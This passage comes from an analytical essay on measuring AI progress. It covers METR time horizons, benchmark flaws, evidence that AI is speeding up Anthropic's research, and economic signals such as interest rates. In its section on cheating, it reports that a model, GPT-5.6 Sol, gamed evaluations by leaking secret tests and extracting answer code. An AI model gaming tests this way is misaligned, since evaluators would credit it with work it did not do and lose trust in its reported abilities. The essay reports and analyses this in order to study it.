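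The later evidence is mixed. METR estimated in November 2026 that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. dprkay (2026) redrew the same points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted them quite well. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's estimate since late 2024. If the two scales are comparable, that is only 17 per cent faster.

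### Running out of long tasks

All these comparisons assume that the tests still work for the newest models. In METR's January set of 228 tasks, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The longest took about 30 hours, according to Todd. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

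When a model can do most of the tasks, its horizon (the task length at which it would succeed half the time) is near or beyond the longest task, so METR has to extrapolate. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 per cent of 16-hour tasks. If its success rate falls by ten percentage points each time task length doubles, its horizon is 32 hours, but if the rate falls by only five points, its horizon is 64 hours. A few long tasks determine METR's estimate of how quickly the success rate falls.

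*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if models must succeed 80 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore a better guide to the newest models, and its trend sometimes differs from that of the 50 per cent horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80 per cent horizon grew quickly with the first reasoning models and then returned to its earlier slope after o3, whereas the 50 per cent horizon showed no clear slowdown.

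To measure a 99 per cent horizon, METR would need many more short tasks, and almost none could be faulty, because a few broken ones could keep even a perfect system below 99 per cent.

Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. If horizons double every four months, those tasks would be too short again within a year or two.

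### Cheating

A model can also pass a task without doing it. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code containing the expected answer.

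METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the attempts in which Sol cheated. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Statistical tests for a change of pace can't compensate for an uncertainty that large.

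If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, undetected cheating will make progress look faster than it is. An organisation that publishes a horizon should therefore also publish the number of suspicious attempts and the results under both ways of counting them.

### Differences between harnesses

In January 2026, METR changed its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages what it remembers, and ran five models on the same tasks with both versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most of the differences were within the range of chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old harness.

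The difference was much larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system must learn to solve. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness that rival developers could not use.

Both scores are informative. The higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do, since people who use AI will also choose software that suits the model. But a trend should be measured with the same harness throughout, because comparing the higher score with an earlier model's score on the Standard harness would mix improvement in the model with improvement in the software, and could make steady progress look like a leap.

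### Errors in the questions

Two widely used benchmarks turned out to contain many faulty problems. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether AI can repair real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent), or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

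The two faults distort the trend in opposite directions. Faulty tests hold down the scores of good systems, so progress seems to stall as models approach the highest score the tests allow. Prior exposure to the problems raises scores without any gain in ability. A flat trend could therefore come from a real slowdown or from the tests' ceiling, and a rising trend could come from better engineering or from memory of the problems.

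In June 2026, Epoch corrected FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of them. Epoch's April study had used the uncorrected version in its mathematics index. The study's method gives some protection against such errors, because a question that strong models answer no better than weak ones gets a low discrimination score and so has little influence on the estimates. The study would still be more convincing if repeated with the corrected problems.

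### Measuring messier work

Some critics think the tests have a deeper fault because their tasks are unlike real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are scored automatically, require no cooperation with others, set few limits on resources and carry little penalty for mistakes. He also thinks the sample of people METR timed is too small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and Naam reports that the tasks AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

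If the gap between tests and real work stayed the same, the doubling time would still indicate the pace of progress. But the gap may grow, because developers can train models directly on work that a computer can check. A fast trend in horizons would then overstate progress on other work.

METR has begun to use other measures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, though this figure is very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 proved to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real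 gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

This measure shows degrees of improvement instead of a pass or a fail, and it counts the price of computing power as well as labour, but it covers only one contest so far. METR (2026) used a limited-budget version of the contest, alongside four other tasks, in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. One of those four tasks tests reasoning about conceptual arguments.

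Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) broadens METR's earlier set of tasks, adding some that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

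A score of zero can't show whether models are getting closer to a useful design, which is the opposite problem to a saturated test. METR could learn more by having the same staff grade each design on a scale, without knowing which model produced it, and by including some designs from people for comparison.

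## Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Time horizons and capability indices measure how fast AI is improving, but not whether AI is contributing to that improvement. Forecasters follow that question more closely than any other, because AI that speeds up AI research would reduce the warning time that every other indicator gives.

Suppose an alarm sounds when a dangerous capability is two years away at the historical pace of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast, the alarm gives one year's notice. If the pace then keeps doubling every year, it gives about nine months. A government that needs 18 months to prepare would have enough time at the old pace, but not in either of the faster cases.

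How far the pace could rise depends on the strength of the feedback. In a simple model, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *g* times as large, which produces another, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

times the original improvement. At 0.5, feedback doubles every improvement and then fades. At 1 or above, the total has no limit.

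In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model, that puts *g* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds only 11 to 25 per cent to each improvement. Naam accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and that powerful models can train smaller ones, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

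### Counting code and asking engineers

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its software. But this share doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and people still had to design the software. An engineer who lets Claude write all the code may spend much of the time saved instructing it and checking the result.

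The amount of code engineers produce is more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI may write longer code for the same job, and engineers may build tools that were not worth building before.

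Anthropic also reported results from its own tests. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But engineers have presumably already made the company's real training code much more efficient, so the same model would find less to improve there. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

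Engineers can also estimate how much AI helps them. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mostly tedious ones, according to Shibu's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025). A few months later, the company's heaviest users estimated that AI had multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of over three, according to a thread quoted by the forum user wunan. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, employees using the best internal model estimated that it multiplied their productivity by about 12, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

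The October figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack. A larger problem is that "12 times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for a similar claim of four times. Anthropic would have to be equally happy to give up its AI systems if every technical employee could instead do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. An engineer who codes four times as fast but thinks at the usual speed falls well short of that standard. The author thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

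METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it.

### Controlled trials

A controlled trial can show whether such estimates are right. In 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

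METR (2025) reported that the developers it studied took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that they had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

Random assignment prevents developers from making AI look more useful than it is by reserving it for the tasks that suit it. But the trial measured only time, and METR describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 systems in one setting. These developers knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from help. The result is weak evidence of what much stronger models do for researchers in late 2026.

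The developers' misjudgment of their own speed may be a more lasting finding. They thought tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their estimate of 12 would fall to 8. That is still far above any estimate of how much faster the company as a whole is progressing, so most of the difference must have another cause.

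METR considers trials that measure developers' speed with and without AI promising for early warning of AI research automation, but these trials have become harder to use. The newer data METR reported in February 2026 on how AI speeds up developers had a selection problem. Developers who have come to rely on AI may refuse to join a trial that sometimes forbids it, or may not submit the tasks they would least like to do without it.

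Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and has no effect on the rest. If each half took an hour without AI, the total falls from 120 minutes to 80. But if the developer submits only tasks from the second half to a trial, the trial finds no effect. Developers are likely to withhold more tasks as AI becomes more useful, so a trial can miss the speedup it is supposed to detect.

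### From lines of code to research

Even a perfect measurement of coding speed would not show how much research benefits. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to calculate the benefit from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, using several standard economic models and assuming that each new line was as good and as concise as one written before 2025. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output.

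A simple model shows how such an inference works. Suppose research output depends on code and on all other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, according to

output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the importance of code. If other work stays the same and code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*. The next table also shows what happens if the additional code is worth less than it seems.

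| Importance of code (*s*) | Code worth 8 times as much | Worth 4 times as much | Worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1/5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In this model, output more than doubles only if code is important and most of the new code is useful, so Anthropic's warning about quality weakens the inference considerably. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him and that Claude checked his math but no other person did. His estimate is also of a researcher's output, while the pace of AI progress depends on computing power too.

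### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. By the company's measurements, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

This index usefully covers research as a whole instead of code alone. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model may have the same blind spots as the system it is rating. The share also doesn't measure speed. By Amdahl's law, even if the 26 per cent took no time, research would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, unless AI also sped up the rest. The share could even rise without saving any time, if researchers gave Claude experiments that they would not otherwise have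 run.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a broader set of measurements, including how a company divides its research spending between people and equipment, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert human control. If researchers moved from writing code to reviewing it, their timesheets would show a change that a productivity poll might miss. Each measure still needs interpretation. For example, spending on equipment also rises when a company buys chips for larger training runs, whether or not AI does any of the research.

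### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most thorough evidence so far. It examines whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

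Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

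METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this conclusion on several different estimates.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth of the AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
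| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Some accounts confuse these ranges. The newsletter thezvi, for instance, labels 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR presents it as a judgement that not all of its team agreed on. Brinsa explains that the 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Most of the other assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

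METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case adding rival models would distort the comparison.

The unreleased models are the most important new evidence. Anthropic finished training one in July, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October. Nobody could tell from Mythos alone whether the change of pace would last or was a single jump. The later models made a lasting change more plausible, and thezvi reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anyone following only public releases would have underestimated the change.

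### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 of the old pace and other causes have added 0.2. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 if the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it has tripled.

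Anthropic made a different comparison in its August risk report. The company said it did not yet believe AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's doubling compares Anthropic with its own past, so both statements could be true. Anthropic had also become less confident, because its best tests no longer registered further improvement. The private version of the report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

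The guess of 80 per cent is based partly on interviews and surveys, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the right figure. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

These interviews also help explain how staff can feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments produce nothing worth keeping.

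METR found no significant bottlenecks in ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic's staff described AI as mainly assisting people, with early signs that it might soon make important contributions on its own.

### What Anthropic withheld

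METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR disclosed where its conclusions depended on missing material, but readers have to trust its judgement about what that material means. METR also acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

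Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

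That argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method but weaker for aggregate figures, such as the speed-up in each stage of development. Outsiders could use those to judge the 80 per cent figure without learning how to reproduce it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

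McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks". A second analysis of the same data would add little independent evidence, but it could settle some disputes if it included figures that METR had to leave out.

### Other explanations

The main rival explanations are that Anthropic spent more, that it was catching up with other companies, and that its benchmarks exaggerate the change.

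METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was already growing when progress was slower, so continued growth at the same rate can't explain why progress sped up. Other inputs, such as staff, data and computing power for experiments, could still explain it. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

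The economists' finding may conflict with METR's less than it seems. Money spent on running AI agents is both an input to research and a use of AI. If Anthropic began to spend as much on agents as on salaries, an economist could record a doubling of inputs while METR recorded a large contribution from AI. To separate the effect of higher spending from AI's contribution, they would need to know how much progress an extra dollar buys when spent on agents instead of people. Naam notes that the economists' analysis does not show how much of the gain came from AI.

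Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up. METR likewise lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high. A company that is behind can learn from what its rivals have shown to be possible, so its progress should slow once it reaches the frontier. Anthropic's unreleased models kept up the faster pace, which is evidence against this explanation, but outsiders can't compare them with rivals' unreleased models.

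OpenAI's internal capabilities index has recently risen only about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's earlier estimate for the industry. If access to strong AI were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI should have accelerated about as much as Anthropic. OpenAI's smaller speed-up favours an explanation specific to Anthropic, unless the two companies measure capabilities on different scales or OpenAI uses its models less effectively.

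Model size, which Todd also suspected, might be one such explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, mentions leaked information that the model belonged to a new, larger tier. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the model's scores.

Anthropic estimated that Mythos was 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. This suggests that Mythos gained more from its size than from better research methods. METR's later evidence weakens that explanation, since it covers more models and includes private data on computing power.

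METR's estimate could also be too low, for two reasons. In its summary (uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* is a German version), METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects on the world. But METR also accepts that the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on open-ended research may have accelerated less.

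### How long AI works without help

Data on real tasks inside AI companies are much less dramatic. OpenAI has published how often its models complete research tasks without human intervention, grouped by the time a person would need. From January to July 2026, the models succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that their 80 per cent time horizon on this work was about 15 minutes, and that performance in July was no better than the average for the period.

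Using OpenAI's November update, Naam put the time horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. A similar chart from Google implies about nine minutes. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR time horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

A short horizon is a serious obstacle to fully automated research. A four-hour project contains 15 stretches of 16 minutes. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of completing each stretch and never corrects an earlier mistake, it will finish the whole project without help only 3.5 per cent of the time (0.8^15). This figure is probably too low, since real systems can correct some mistakes, but researchers still have to supervise long projects because errors accumulate.

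Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing Naam's two ratios by ten would leave 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps. If horizons double every four months, these equal about seven and eight months of progress, so the forecasts would be early but hardly refuted.

But a constant factor can't explain slow growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. This may be because researchers give AI harder tasks as it improves. OpenAI could check this by giving each new model the same sample of past tasks.

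These figures are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI can do AI research by itself than against METR's claim, which is mainly about assistance. A model that needs a correction every 16 minutes can still save a researcher several hours a day. Two companies whose models have the same horizon on unaided work could see very different gains in speed, depending on how quickly their staff notice mistakes and how many agents each person can supervise.

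### How far forecasts should move

METR's findings led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The findings were less surprising to anyone who had read the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, in which Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

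The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group pushed its forecasts back in December 2025, then moved them earlier in April 2026 and again in November. Progress is now several months ahead of the original scenario, by thezvi's estimate, but Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Whether AI 2027 is "on track" therefore depends on whether it is judged by the speed of research, as thezvi does, or by the length of the tasks AI can do unaided, as Naam does.

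A forecaster can reasonably change direction, since evidence can point either way. Whether the November revision was proportionate depends on what the group had already assumed. For a hypothetical milestone four years away at the historical pace, the next table shows how long a forecaster would have expected to wait before METR's report came out, and how long they would expect to wait after accepting its lower estimate (1.4) or its main estimate (1.9).

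| Pace assumed beforehand | Wait before the report | Wait at 1.4 | Wait at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48 months | 34 months | 25 months |
| 1.3 | 37 months | 34 months | 25 months |
| 1.7 | 28 months | 34 months | 25 months |

A forecaster who had assumed no acceleration should move the date one to two years earlier. One who had already assumed an acceleration of 1.7, perhaps because of Mythos, should move it at most three months earlier and might move it later. The AECI trend since October 2025 includes Mythos, so a forecaster who had revised an estimate in April because of that model would count it twice by treating METR's whole 1.9 as new.

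A larger revision is reasonable only if one also expects the pace to keep rising. If the pace starts at 1.9 and doubles every year, the wait falls from 25 months to 16. Benjamin Todd projects from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a share that rises quickly from almost nothing must rise more slowly as it nears 100 per cent, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

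How much to revise a forecast therefore depends less on whether the current pace is 1.7 or 1.9 than on whether bottlenecks will appear. METR saw data on that question, but Anthropic redacted the details, so forecasters outside the company have to decide how much weight to give a conclusion that METR holds with little confidence.

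## Signals from the economy and financial markets

Unlike the evidence from inside AI companies, economic statistics and market prices are open to anyone, but many things besides AI influence them.

The economist Anton Korinek recommends watching four kinds of sign that artificial general intelligence is near. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, lists them as:

- research breakthroughs, above all those that automate research itself;
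- new products and their scores on established tests;
- the use of AI across the economy;
- financial markets, where investment, share prices and interest rates may all rise.

He thinks nothing can replace using AI products oneself. He often learns what AI can do from younger colleagues, because older economists have been slower to adopt it and so find its progress harder to judge. He warns that financial markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts, but values them because their prices reflect expectations about the future.

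### Nordhaus's tests

Some computer scientists expect an economic singularity, in which advances in information technology make growth accelerate without limit. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposed tests that would give early warning of one.

The tests come from a model in which the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per hour of labour, so spending on computing rises by 19 per cent relative to the wage bill. With an elasticity of 0.75, they use about 1.7 times as much, and spending on computing falls by 16 per cent relative to the wage bill.

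If the elasticity is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of production, and growth accelerates because an economy can add machines much faster than workers. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually make little difference.

Nordhaus simulates an economy in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth passes 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. After about 70 years, growth is extremely fast. Wages also rise very fast, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

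The table gives the six tests and their results for the United States from a draft, Nordhaus (2017).

| Test | Why growth driven by AI should pass it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Machines can take over more work as they get cheaper | Ambiguous: estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Machines help to produce better machines | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
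| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work | Passed: the share rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Firms accumulate information capital | Failed: the ratio fell slowly after 1960 |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Firms buy software and computers instead of other equipment | Passed, although the share of computers themselves fell in the latest period |
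| Productivity accelerates in other industries | Improvements in computers that statisticians overlook should still help the firms that use them | Failed, on data up to 2014 |

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that are quickly getting cheaper, which would raise growth, but only up to a limit. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, consumers tended to shift away from such goods, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

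Even the two tests that passed suggested that a singularity was about a century away or more. If capital's share kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. But this straight-line projection may put the date too late, because in the model faster growth leads to more capital, which speeds up the rise in capital's share.

The model also leaves out the possibility that worries forecasters most, that AI could speed up AI research. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on an earlier draft, observes that growth accelerates in the simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. With this feedback loop, capital would improve by more than 10 per cent a year and the singularity would come sooner. Statistics from before 2015 could hardly have revealed such a loop. The failed tests are therefore good evidence that no singularity was under way then,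 but weak evidence about when one might begin.

### What later data show

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) applies a revised set of tests every month. The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It dropped the tests of the elasticity of substitution and of overlooked productivity gains because timely estimates are hard to get. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could rise if firms accumulate machines before the machines produce much, and fall if each machine later produces far more. Nordhaus's failed result on this test is therefore less reassuring.

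In July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its 12 indicators came out as follows:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
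| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of how much spending on a product ends up with capital |

The lab grades each indicator by estimating how much it varied up to 2019 and simulating the range to expect if its trend had stopped in 2010. It counts a reading in the top 5 per cent of that range as strong evidence and one in the next 15 per cent as mild. Even if nothing had changed, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would show mild or strong evidence by chance. Six did, but both of the strong ones had been rising since long before modern AI, so their readings mostly reflect an old trend.

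The grades can also exaggerate small movements. In the June edition, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates "neutral". A month later it changed the rating to "mild" but gave the same explanation.

Capital's share of the final price of electronics, counted through the whole supply chain, may be the most specific of the 12 indicators. It would reach 100 per cent if machines made machines without human labour, and few other developments would push it that far. The share has been flat or fallen slightly.

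### The interest-rate argument

Production statistics describe the recent past, but bond prices depend on what investors expect over decades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract savings.

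The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *σ* shows how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Any risk of extinction adds to *ρ*.

Suppose *ρ* is 1 per cent and *σ* is 1. If people expect growth of 1 per cent a year, the real interest rate is 2 per cent. If they expect growth of 30 per cent, the level that Chow and colleagues use to define beneficial transformative AI, the rate is 31 per cent. If they expect growth of 1 per cent and an extinction risk of 2 per cent a year, the rate is about 4 per cent.

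The argument does not work as well for shares. Faster growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. But low rates rule out less than they might seem to. Suppose investors think that growth might jump from 1 to 30 per cent in 20 years' time. Under the same assumptions, the yield on a 30-year inflation-protected bond would depend on how likely they think the jump is:

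| Chance of the jump | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10 per cent chance that transformative AI makes people much richer before a long-term bond pays out would raise the bond's yield by only a third of a percentage point. The payout would be worth little to an owner who was already rich, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the future in which AI doesn't transform the economy. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would have the same effect. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide an increase that small. Low yields are therefore evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but they don't show that investors dismiss it.

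Chow and colleagues support their theory with data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters expect faster growth, real interest rates tend to be higher. But no country in the data faced growth anywhere near 30 per cent, so the evidence comes from much smaller changes.

### Objections to the argument

Prices can reflect only what traders know and are willing to bet on. If few traders follow AI closely, those few may not have enough money to move a market as large as the one for US government debt. A trader who expects transformative AI in 20 years could bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before being proved right. Even then, the winnings might be of little use if AI had by then made everyone rich or killed everyone.

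A trader can profit much sooner if other investors come to share the same view. If the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rose by one percentage point, the bond's price would fall by about 26 per cent. So the objection is strongest if informed traders expect everyone else to remain sceptical until the end.

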